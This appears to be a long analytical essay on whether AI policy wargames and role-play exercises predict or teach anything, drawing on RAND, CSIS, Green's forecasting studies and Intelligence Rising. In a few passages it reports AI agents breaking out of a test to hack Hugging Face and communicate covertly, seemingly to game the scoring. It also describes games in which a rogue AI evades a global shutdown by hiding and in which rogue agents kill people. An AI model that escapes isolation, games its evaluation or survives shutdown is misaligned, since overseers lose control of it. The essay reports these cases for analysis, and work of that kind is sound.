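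In the Russia game, an attack on the power grid in midwinter had indirectly caused a few deaths. One private security firm blamed Moscow, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to name Russia and start retaliating anyway, because a long delay might encourage further attacks. Others thought allies would not support using force on this evidence.

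In the Iran game, an attack had destroyed the Hoover Dam and killed thousands of people, and the intelligence agencies blamed Iran with high confidence. The players immediately called for military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", meaning physical force, 20 times, compared with twice in the Russia game.

The contrast suggests that certainty leads to stronger retaliation, but it can't show how much, because the Iran attack also killed far more people and Iran is a weaker opponent than Russia. Harding acknowledges this and wants to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

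In the China game, an attack on a water plant in Chicago had poisoned thousands of people, and the agencies believed, with little confidence, that China was responsible. China had also just imposed a quarantine on Taiwan, which seemed to ease the players' doubts. They had some reason to treat the quarantine as evidence, since China would benefit from distracting the United States. But anyone else who wanted the two countries to fight would choose the same moment, and an AI agent's attack during a Taiwan crisis might well be mistaken for a Chinese one.

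Waiting can also do less harm than it seems to. In the Russia game, a player with expertise in cyber operations explained that the United States had no cyberattack ready and would need weeks to prepare one. A few more days of investigation would hardly have delayed that retaliation, though they could have delayed a public accusation or a military strike.

Uncertainty about future attacks had the opposite effect to uncertainty about the attacker. Smith and colleagues report that not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed players in Robot Insurgency towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even where prevention would be disruptive. A President who is unsure both who attacked and whether they will attack again therefore faces pressure both to hold back and to act. Strengthening defences relieves some of this pressure because it prevents harm without requiring an accusation.

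### When nobody knows what the AI can do

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which players know who the main parties are but not whether to believe what they hear about the technology. Players had to judge whether China's plan to reach AGI within a year was realistic, and whether an American company had already reached it. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted government support.

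Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American AI companies. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Money and electricity would probably be useful even if the company's claim turned out to be false. Sharing classified data is riskier, because the government can't take back what the company has learned from it.

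The players disagreed about what reaching AGI first would mean. Those who thought it would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

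The players disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. A player who defined AGI partly by its ability to become superhuman quickly would take the company's announcement as a warning that very little time was left. Before arguing about the response, the group could have asked the company what its system could do and how fast it was improving.

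People who expect a breakthrough to bring a lasting advantage have the most reason to act on a report of one before anyone has checked it, since they think they could lose everything by waiting. This reasoning is sound if they are right about the advantage, but it makes them easy to fool. An official in Beijing who reasoned the same way might respond to an unverified American breakthrough by speeding up China's programme or sabotaging the American one.

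The Viral Uplift scenario raises similar doubts about biology. An AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, and several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. Players debated whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular groups that might misuse them.

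These two debates are linked. If AI mostly helps people who already have laboratories and training, the authorities can watch a limited number of suspects. If it lets almost anyone make a dangerous virus, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks better. The players recognised that restrictions would also have a drawback, because they would slow useful research and business.

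The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sensible priority when so much is unknown, because an outbreak has to be detected whether it comes from an accident, an attack or nature. Deterrence doesn't cover all three, since a threat of retaliation does not stop an accident.

RAND Europe has used the same format with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. There was no agreed point at which such attacks become a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

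| Scenario | Runs and players | Main unknown | What players widely wanted | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Who or what attacked | Fast analysis of AI, stronger infrastructure and a response plan | Whether to confront China or work with it |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | Whether claims about AGI are true and how much being first matters | Better government understanding of AI and a way to work with companies | Whether to race China or seek an understanding |
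| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | How much AI adds to biological threats | Disease surveillance and early warning | Whether to restrict models or target dangerous groups |
| FlowGPT | 3 runs, 15–20 players each | Whether the attacks are a national crisis | Agreed thresholds and independent tests of AI | How widely to share intelligence |

The rows differ less in what players wanted than in what they would do. People who disagree about China can easily agree that they need better information about it. That agreement can help a government decide what to pay for, but it doesn't settle what to do, and better information might not settle it either. Players who knew for certain that the American company had reached AGI could still disagree about whether to race.

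### Whom to tell and whom to rely on

Players who don't know what is happening still have to decide what to tell other people. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed how to address the public. Some thought civilians should help with defence, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that frightened people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. Both groups agreed only that the government would need a clear message. The European officials found specific, practical information for the people most at risk more useful than a general warning or silence. A government can often give such information before it identifies the culprit, because a power company can fix a weakness without knowing who is exploiting it.

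Sharing information with other governments is harder, because it reveals how much Washington or Berlin knows. The European officials debated whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A warning about the weakness that criminals are exploiting helps every country defend itself, but it shows a hostile intelligence service where to attack anyone who hasn't fixed it yet. Secrecy protects much less when a rogue AI is already everywhere, which is one reason the Robot Insurgency players were so ready to talk to Beijing in the second turn. The European officials also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

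When officials can't judge an AI themselves, they have to rely on the company that built it. In the FlowGPT crisis, the governments had no trustworthy test of the model's risks, so they used the developer's own assessment. They had also funded and praised the developer, so acting against it would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Governments' influence over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use, because criminals could switch to the new model. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use funding and public contracts to get more information from developers. Governments would have to do this before a crisis.

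In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises. It suggests that AI developers could set up formal routes for reporting dangers to senior managers, that insurers and large customers could reward safer companies, and that employers and unions could help workers prepare for change. These ideas are reasonable, but it is hard to tell what the exercises contributed because the paper combines three kinds of evidence. Girven also names a scenario called Cyber Surprise, without giving its results.

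### What can a two-hour discussion measure?

All of RAND's findings come from discussions of about two hours, in which players mostly considered options that their fictional staff had prepared and nobody played the attacker. A sceptic could reasonably call this an elaborate opinion survey. The players lose nothing if their advice is wrong, and someone who calmly recommends talking to China during a game might act differently after 26 real deaths.

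RAND chose the light format so that it could hear from many different groups, which makes sense if the aim is to collect ideas. If a useful concern has a 20% chance of coming up in any one group, and the groups are independent, it has a 59% chance of coming up in at least one of four short games and an 89% chance in at least one of ten, compared with 20% in a single long game. The warning about telecommunications in Robot Insurgency came up in only one of four groups, so RAND could easily have missed it with fewer runs.

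Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. For that purpose, opinions may be good enough. However sincere the players were, an engineer can check whether the country has backup communications, and anyone can see that mobilising against China makes it harder to cooperate with China. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise of this kind that brought officials and industry together to help build agreement on a national strategy for a then-new problem. But Girven also hopes the runs will provide evidence of how people reason and falter under deep uncertainty, and the sceptic's objection is much more damaging to this second aim.

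All four groups discussed attribution and shutdowns partly because of the organisers' prompts. The organisers invited the Robot Insurgency players to consider who was responsible, and the scenario for the first turn included military options and the possibility of shutting down digital systems. The groups' agreement shows that people find these problems important when someone raises them, but not that a real President's advisers would think of them first.

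The CSIS games suggest another reason to be careful with notes of a discussion. Players in the China game used the word "economic" 26 times, far more than in the other two games, but only a quarter of them included any economic action against China when they wrote down what they would do. Counting what they talked about would have misrepresented what they chose. RAND could reduce this problem by asking each player to write down a recommendation, and how sure they are of it, before and after each discussion.

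The lack of an opponent matters most for recommendations that depend on how an opponent would respond. Every Robot Insurgency group wanted to work with China, but no one played China, so no one could refuse, demand concessions or use the talks to gain time. *Red Kraken*, from CSIS, describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress from both parties played Washington against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. These players at least faced an adversary that made its own moves, whether or not it acted like the real Chinese government.

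RAND's two-hour exercise imitates a real cabinet meeting fairly well, since cabinet officials also discuss options that their staff have prepared, often without much time or technical knowledge. However, it leaves out the weeks of consequences that follow. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND chose those groups at random and kept everything else the same, it could find out whether better attribution changes the players' advice or only makes them more confident in it.

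## Do role-play games predict what people really do?

Nobody can yet check most of the advice that players gave in RAND's AI exercises, because the crises they faced have not happened. Forecasting researchers avoid this problem by having people act out real conflicts with the names changed, then comparing the players' decision with the one the real parties made.

Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) reviewed the early tests. Role-players' decisions matched the real ones in 56% of 143 predictions, while experts who simply gave their opinion were right in 16% of 172. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, extended this work. His *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) added new conflicts and compared role-players' predictions with those of game theorists. His *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005)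 added three more conflicts and combined the results.

The papers compare three methods of forecasting how conflicts turn out. In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and their decision is the forecast. In unaided judgement, people read about the conflict and choose the most likely outcome without a formal method. In the third method, game theorists read the same material and can use any expertise they have.

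### Eight disguised conflicts

In the Nurses Dispute, each run had five players: two for management, two for the union and one mediator. Green gave each player a role description and an account of the dispute. The nurses had gone on strike because management was offering them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. The players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, the players chose the outcome closest to their agreement from a fixed list that they could see throughout the run. In 18 of the 22 runs, they chose the outcome that had really happened.

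Nearly all the players were university students with no special knowledge of the subject. In one session, Green used union negotiators, managers and professional mediators instead. Their two groups had still not agreed after an hour and a half, but both picked the real outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict, with the number of forecasts in brackets. The chance column shows how often someone picking from the list at random would be right.

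| Conflict | What the parties had to settle | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | Whether the Dutch government would give in to artists who wanted financial support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan | Whether American football players would strike over their share of revenue, and for how long | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
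| Distribution Channel | Whether supermarkets would sell a manufacturer's appliances | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telco Takeover | Whether two American telephone companies would agree on a sale, and on whose terms | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Zenith Investment | Whether a steel company would buy no new plants, one or two | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Personal Grievance | How an employee and her manager would resolve a dispute over her pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
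| Water Dispute | Whether Iraq would attack Syria over the Euphrates or Syria would release more water | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses Dispute | How nurses and management would settle a strike over pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average | | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

Simulated interaction did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of it beating them every time would be 1 in 2^8, or about 0.4%. People did not expect this result. When Green and Armstrong surveyed 77 people before giving talks on the subject, the median expected accuracy was 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

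A wrong forecast can still be useful. Someone who expected the steel company to buy one plant, when it bought two, was better prepared than someone who expected it to buy none. Green therefore had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6. The game theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from random choices.

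Taking the most common outcome across the runs of each conflict did better still, giving the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. This works even when most runs are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. Only four of the ten Telco Takeover runs reached the real decision, but it was still the most common outcome because the other six were split among the alternatives.

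Combining runs fails when they share a mistake. Most Artists' Protest groups expected less than the full concession the government made, and more runs would probably only have made the wrong answer look more certain. But 13 of the 14 groups expected the government to concede something, which would have been a useful warning to its ministers. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight extends from 47% to nearly 100%.

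### Did the game theorists get a fair chance?

The journal that published Green's first paper also printed comments on it. Paul Goodwin and, separately, Ido Erev and colleagues suggested that game theorists might do better with some kinds of conflict than others. In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green argued that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

His 2005 paper gave a better answer because it tested the objection. Green looked at the kinds of conflict game theorists had tried to forecast. These included conflicts over civil unrest, new competitors and shared resources, and conflicts among a few parties who know each other and interact repeatedly. All eight of his conflicts fit at least one of these descriptions to some degree. The game theorists did score higher on the three new conflicts (39%) than on the earlier five (26%), but simulated interaction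 scored 63% on the new conflicts and 61% on the earlier ones.

More experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time and the others 29%. Spending longer on a forecast didn't help either.

The experiments test game theorists better than they test game theory, because Green found no sign that any of the theorists had built a formal model of a conflict. Of the 558 people he e-mailed for the first study, 21 sent back forecasts, and ten of those who declined said that game theory was unsuitable for these problems or that they had too little information. A fairer test of the theory would require each forecaster to model the conflict by writing down the players, their options and their payoffs, and then to forecast the outcome the model implied.

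In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) thought the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They were volunteers who knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students who happened to be in class. Armstrong also objected to including a sixth conflict from the first study, Panalba Drug Policy, and Green left it out of the combined results.

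In the Panalba case, a drug company's directors had to decide what to do about one of their drugs, in a conflict with its consumers. All the role-players were directors, and nobody played the consumers. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, the role-players 76% and unaided judges 34%. Armstrong left the case out because the role-players had no opponent to interact with. That is a sound reason, but leaving it out also widens role-play's lead over the game theorists. The first study's averages were 64% for role-play and 37% for the game theorists with Panalba, and 61% and 28% without it.

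The Panalba result also bears on RAND's Day After AGI exercises, where everyone plays the same side. It suggests that a group can sometimes forecast what a committee will decide without anyone playing the other side. But a company's directors have fairly clear interests, and the game theorists did even better by assuming that the directors would pursue them. The interests of a President's advisers are much less clear when they face an attacker they can't identify.

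Green's evidence is also less independent than the number of forecasts suggests. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in his first study, 119 came from Armstrong's earlier research. Armstrong discloses that, with the editor's permission, he promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. He expected the reviewers to reject it because its findings were surprising. He may have been right, but the promise weakened peer review as a check on the paper. Green published his materials and procedures, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the same conflicts.

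For six of the eight conflicts, people wrote the list of possible outcomes after the conflict had ended, when they could make sure it included the real decision. A forecaster working in advance can't do that. Simulated interaction averaged 71% on the two exceptions, the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute, and 59% on the other six. Two conflicts are too few to settle whether hindsight in writing the lists produced the good results, but they give no sign that it did.

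### Is it the acting that helps?

Role-players seem to predict decisions well for reasons beyond considering each party's point of view. Negotiators often advise people to consider the other side's view, which anyone can do without a game. Green and Armstrong tested this advice on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 postgraduates at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think through how each party would see the situation and then forecast its decision. The naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

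Thinking about the roles therefore barely helped, at least for these people and conflicts. This may be because a forecaster working alone has to imagine every offer and reply, and an early mistake can make the later guesses wrong too. In a role-play, a real person answers each offer. The Zenith Investment runs had ten players, and few people could keep track of the rivalries among ten managers.

But the comparison changed two things at once, because the role-players both interacted and worked in groups. Groups may forecast better than individuals for reasons unrelated to acting. In some of Armstrong's earlier tests, pairs of judges discussed a problem before forecasting, and unaided judgement still did badly, but pairs are smaller than most role-play groups. To separate the effects of acting and group work, a researcher could give the Nurses Dispute material to groups of five, then ask half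 the groups to act it out and the other half to discuss it as outsiders.

Expertise alone doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices for the eight conflicts, and the experts' unaided forecasts were little better than the novices'. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts did better when they listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were and matched their outcomes to the options. This raised their accuracy from 32% to 46%, and experts who could draw on close analogies reached 60%, about as good as the student role-players. Forecasters have hundreds of analogies for a pay dispute, but no close ones for how two governments will behave when one of them is about to build a superintelligence.

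### From one meeting to years of change

Green's results support using games for conflicts like the ones he studied, which each had a few known parties, a short list of possible outcomes and one imminent decision. Some decisions about AI fit this description. For example, a regulator and a company might have a month to agree on whether the company may release a model. Ten groups could each spend an hour acting out the negotiation and then choose from a list: release on time, release with restrictions, delay or cancel. Judging by Green's eight conflicts, the most common result would deserve more trust than a panel's opinion.

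Players may not need to be experts. In the Water Dispute, students playing two Middle Eastern governments close to war reached the real outcome in nine of ten runs. This is mildly reassuring for AI games, in which Westerners usually play the Chinese government. But the Water Dispute was the easiest conflict for the game theorists to predict and one of the easiest for unaided judges, so perhaps almost any government would have chosen the same outcome.

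The students also had an accurate description of the conflict, from people who had studied it or taken part in it. It listed the parties that mattered, what each one wanted and what had already happened. In a game about 2030, the organisers have to guess these things. If they leave out a company that turns out to matter, or give an AI abilities it will not have, the players may behave realistically in a situation that never arises.

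Errors also accumulate over a long game. If players have a 62% chance of matching reality at each important decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance that a run matches reality at five decisions in a row is 0.62^5, or about 9%. For ten decisions it is less than 1%. This calculation counts every mismatch as a failure, although some make no difference to the final outcome. It also assumes that accuracy stays at 62%, which is too high after the first mismatch, because the players who scored 62% had a true description of the situation and players in a long game no longer do.

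Open-ended games also lack a baseline for judging their accuracy. A forecaster who picks at random from four outcomes will be right a quarter of the time, so 62% is clearly better than chance. In Intelligence Rising, players can do almost anything, and nobody knows how often a story made up at random would resemble later events.

Combining runs is also harder. Answers are comparable when every group chooses from the same list, but each run of the AI Futures Project's exercise produces a different story, in which the AI may have different goals and the players may face different crises. An organiser could still compare one decision across runs, such as whether the American government takes over the leading AI company, but only if each group reaches that decision under similar conditions.

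These problems grow as a game moves further from the present, so the first turn of a long game is probably a better forecast than the last. The first turn starts from the present and involves real parties. By the last turn, the players are responding to several years of events that they and the facilitator invented. Reports on AI games usually focus on the endings.

### Games about events that then happened

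Some games have simulated events that had not yet happened. Green describes the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the rival companies' managers in several trading simulations. The players' behaviour differed so much from what the executives believed would and should happen that they ignored it. One of the company's general managers said the role-play had foretold the future, as they later learned to their detriment. This is one manager's recollection, but he had little reason to invent a story that made his company look foolish.

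Armstrong and a colleague compared forecasts of a royalty negotiation between an institute of forecasters and the publisher of its journal. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. The contract was cancelled. Both methods had wrongly favoured an agreement, but role-play gave the actual outcome 3.5 times the probability. That difference could change a decision. If cancellation would cost 100 and avoiding it would cost 20, paying to avoid it would be worthwhile at a 42% risk but not at 12%.

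Military and government games are better known but harder to judge. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role playing as a forecasting tool*, senior American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. The role-play suggested that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored the result. In one such game, Sigma II-64, senior officials met at the Pentagon in September 1964, and the outcome gave little reason to think that bombing would make Hanoi give up. Sustained bombing began the following March, and Hanoi didn't give up. The players were right about Hanoi's decision to persist, which is the kind of decision Green's method tries to forecast. But nobody can check whether not bombing would have worked better, because the United States did bomb.

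Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises run by the US Department of Health and Human Services in 2019, matched the COVID-19 pandemic in some ways but not others. The scenario was a respiratory virus that travellers bring back from China. Federal and state officials, mostly playing themselves, argued over who was in charge and discovered that they would run short of protective equipment. Both problems appeared within months of the start of the real pandemic in 2020. But the organisers had chosen a new strain of influenza, a disease for which manufacturers already knew how to make vaccines, and they imagined about 586,000 American deaths. The real virus was a coronavirus, and it killed more than a million Americans.

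The virus's Chinese origin is the most striking match, but it is the least informative because the organisers wrote it into the scenario before anyone played, and earlier outbreaks had made it an obvious choice. The confusion over authority is better evidence that the exercise could predict behaviour, since the participants produced it themselves. They were forecasting their own agencies, which they knew far better than an American player knows the Chinese leadership.

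These cases don't show how often such games are right. People remember Sigma II-64 because the war went badly and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed. If another exercise warned of a disaster that never came, few people have any reason to look up its report. The RAND planning games that Brown and Paxson compared with later events are a useful corrective because they weren't chosen as famous successes. Unforeseen changes in policy and technology made those games inaccurate, and AI games are especially vulnerable to such changes.

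### AI games and events up to 2026

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected, not convinced that the game's pace was accurate. The short timetable also kept the political world familiar until the end of the game. Looking back in 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found to their chagrin that the faster pace had been "surprisingly more accurate" than their real expectations.

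The designers chose this pace before anyone played, largely for teaching purposes, so its accuracy is a success for their assumption rather than for role-play as a method. The game does show that players can come to take seriously a possibility that the designers themselves consider unlikely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both specialists and professional forecasters underestimated AI's progress on the questions with answers due in 2024 or 2025, so almost any game with a fast timetable would have looked good by comparison.

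The designers were less successful with the companies. Their players ran large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, although start-ups went on to build many of the most innovative systems. The designers picked Microsoft mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. One team therefore represented both companies, so no run could show a start-up's leaders disagreeing with its main investor.

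The designers had also watched top researchers gather at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and built into the game the idea that talent attracts more talent. Then OpenAI and Anthropic grew into serious rivals, and computing power became the main source of advantage. The designers later added a rule for computing power at a participant's request. If a run played after that change featured a struggle over chips, it would reflect news the designers already had. Anyone comparing the game with events needs to know which version each group played.

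The game partly predicted the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It had included a boom in AI products, but not a chatbot that huge numbers of people suddenly started using. The facilitators admit they were emotionally unprepared for it, despite having spent years describing rapid progress to other people, but they think the game helped them adjust their plans afterwards.

Two events in 2026 resemble situations from the games more closely. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed its most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern, so the game does not seem to have predicted OpenAI's decision.

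A defender of the game could reply that the teams were deciding about radically transformative AI at the end of a race, when waiting meant losing, while OpenAI was deciding about one model among many and could train another. That may well explain the difference. But if OpenAI had released the model, the same defender could have cited the release as confirmation. Because the finding fits either decision, it could not have predicted which one OpenAI would make.

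In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, and that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. The break-in resembles RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario from the year before, but RAND's agents killed people and took over factories for unknown reasons, while the real agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. As with Crimson Contagion, the organisers of RAND's game wrote the attack into the scenario, so the players never had to predict it.

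The break-in makes RAND's scenario seem less far-fetched, and officials who had played it may have found the news easier to understand. But the break-in is little evidence of whether the players' advice, such as working with China, would help.

Matches like these are easy to find after the fact. Suppose that a series of games produces 20 general themes, such as theft of AI secrets, a dispute over chips or an accident with autonomous agents, and that each has a 20% chance of coming true within a few years, whether or not the games have any predictive value. On average four will come true, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. A reader who hears only about the matches will think the games are very good at prediction. To judge them, the reader would also need to know which themes did not come true and which important events no game included.

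The themes would also need to be specific. "AI agents will cause a security incident" could fit hundreds of events, while "agents in a company's own test will break into another company by the end of 2026" fits very few. The second prediction would be much more impressive if it came true, especially if informed people who had never played a game had considered it unlikely. Many players of Intelligence Rising were already worried about theft, races and misaligned AI before they played, so when one of these worries comes true, it may have come from the literature they had read rather than from the game.

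OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra would have suited Green's method well because the parties were known, the options were few and the planned release was only weeks away. Groups could have acted out the meeting beforehand, playing the chief executive, the safety chief and the people waiting to sell the model. The organisers could have sealed the results and scored them once the company had decided.

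## What do games change in the people and organisations that play them?

A game that predicts nothing could still be worth playing if it leaves people better prepared for what happens. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that games teach by experience. They think a leader who has lived through an imaginary crisis will cope better with a real one, even if the details differ.

### Living through a story

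Players of a game, unlike readers of a novel, feel responsible for how the story turns out, because they create part of it. Perla and McGrady distinguish the story that the designers present from the one that players construct through their choices. In a pandemic game, a player who closes the airports has to defend the decision to the other players, and may then learn that medicines have stopped arriving. Players also have to work within the limits of a role. Someone who thinks governments are lazy about regulating AI may find, when playing the President, that other emergencies take up the whole turn.

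Perla and McGrady accept that no game can fully reproduce the stress of a disaster, because nobody really dies. But they think a game comes closer than a written plan, which seldom causes any stress.

Perla and McGrady use an experiment to explain why stories affect people. Students read one of two passages about how George Washington became the first American president. One was factual, and the other made the outcome seem uncertain. Students who read the second passage took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president, although they all knew it. The experimenters concluded that people briefly believe a story before a slower process sorts fact from fiction. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much".

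The experiment also fits awkwardly with Perla and McGrady's theory. They say that people check a story more carefully when they may have to act on it. Players act constantly, so they should be more sceptical than readers, but Perla and McGrady conclude that acting makes players believe more. Perhaps a move in a game doesn't count as real action. The experiment can't show whether it does, because its students only read.

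Games have a mixed record as preparation. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Repetition may explain the difference, since the Navy played for two decades, but the Navy also had many other advantages by 1945.

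### What players of AI games learn

Playing Intelligence Rising sometimes changed people's beliefs more than its facilitators expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI, which might otherwise have seemed too speculative or controversial to raise at work. Many players became humbler about planning after other teams, pursuing their own goals, wrecked their strategies. They also learned how much depends on computer security and computing power.

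The facilitators stress that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games, which can't show whether the changes lasted. They also write that playing often works better than abstract discussion, but they had no comparison group that only discussed. The rules may explain some of the change. Players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophe later, as one would expect when the most dangerous technologies come last in the technology tree.

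The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict. They also came to think that information and lobbying won't change how companies and governments develop AI unless their incentives change too. The facilitators already knew the subject well, so games can evidently change the views of more than just newcomers. But they had decided the results of many of the attacks that worried them, and the rules gave a losing team a reason to attack. Real events between 2020 and 2024 may also have influenced their views.

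Adler writes that playing changed how he thinks about AI risk. He already believed that controlling AI is hard, but the game let him see the problem from the position of a misaligned AI trying to succeed among people who might stop it. That could help someone who designs safeguards and normally sees only the developer's side. However, he may have learned more about how a clever human would behave in the AI's place than about how an AI would.

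*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game run in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, that taught its players that a rogue AI could survive a worldwide shutdown even after giving clear warning. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. When the AI openly rebelled, they unplugged its servers all over the world. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months of game time and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to regain power.

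Officials can check part of this lesson without a game by working out how long it would take to shut down data centres in several countries. Whether a superintelligence could survive on a few computers and outwit everyone is a technical question, and agreement among players at the end of a game doesn't settle it.

Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adapted version of the same exercise in Warsaw in September 2025. Their roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers and campaigners. Some concluded that ordinary campaigning no longer had time to work and that they would soon lose their chance to influence the future. But the game lasted only four rounds, and AGI arrived after the second, so campaigners had little time whatever they did.

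Before-and-after surveys would be better evidence than these accounts. According to CSER, the Intelligence Rising team surveys participants before and after they play and observes them during the game. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate evaluation by Lara Mani and others, based on surveys and interviews. The journal version of their study, published in February 2025, still described it as forthcoming. Mani also helped design the game, so an outside evaluation would still be useful.

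A survey at Harvard shows why studies of games need a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that this risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. If players' estimates rose by a similar amount after a game, the role-play might have added nothing to the effect of spending a few hours on the subject. The Harvard audience was also far from typical, since 57% already put the risk at 40% or higher before the event.

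Researchers have run controlled studies of other kinds of games. Traci Sitzmann's 2011 meta-analysis combined 65 samples, totalling 6,476 trainees, to compare computer-based simulation games with other training or none. Trainees who played scored 11% higher on factual knowledge, 14% higher on knowledge of how to do a task and 9% higher on retention, and were 20% more confident in their ability. But they learned less than comparison groups whose training actively engaged them.

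These games taught skills that a trainer could test, which most AI games don't. The measures also aren't strictly comparable, but the larger gain in confidence is a reason for caution about games about the future, because nobody can yet check the players' answers. A fair test of an AI game would compare it with a lively workshop that used the same briefing without roles or moves.

### When a story convinces too well

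A player who sees a simulated AI race end in disaster will probably become more worried about real races. How much more worried they should be depends on how often the game would end that way even if real races were fairly safe.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that AI races are very dangerous. If the rules produce a disaster in 80% of runs whether or not races are very dangerous, a disaster in the game is no evidence about real races, and the player should stay at 10%. Now suppose the game is somewhat realistic, so that disaster would occur in 80% of runs if races were very dangerous and in 40% if they were not. After one disaster, the player's estimate should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. If it rises to 50%, the story has influenced the player far more than the evidence justifies.

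Players can also change their minds for better reasons than how the game ended. An opponent may make a good argument, or a player may notice that a treaty has no inspections. Someone who only heard about the run could find these reasons just as convincing.

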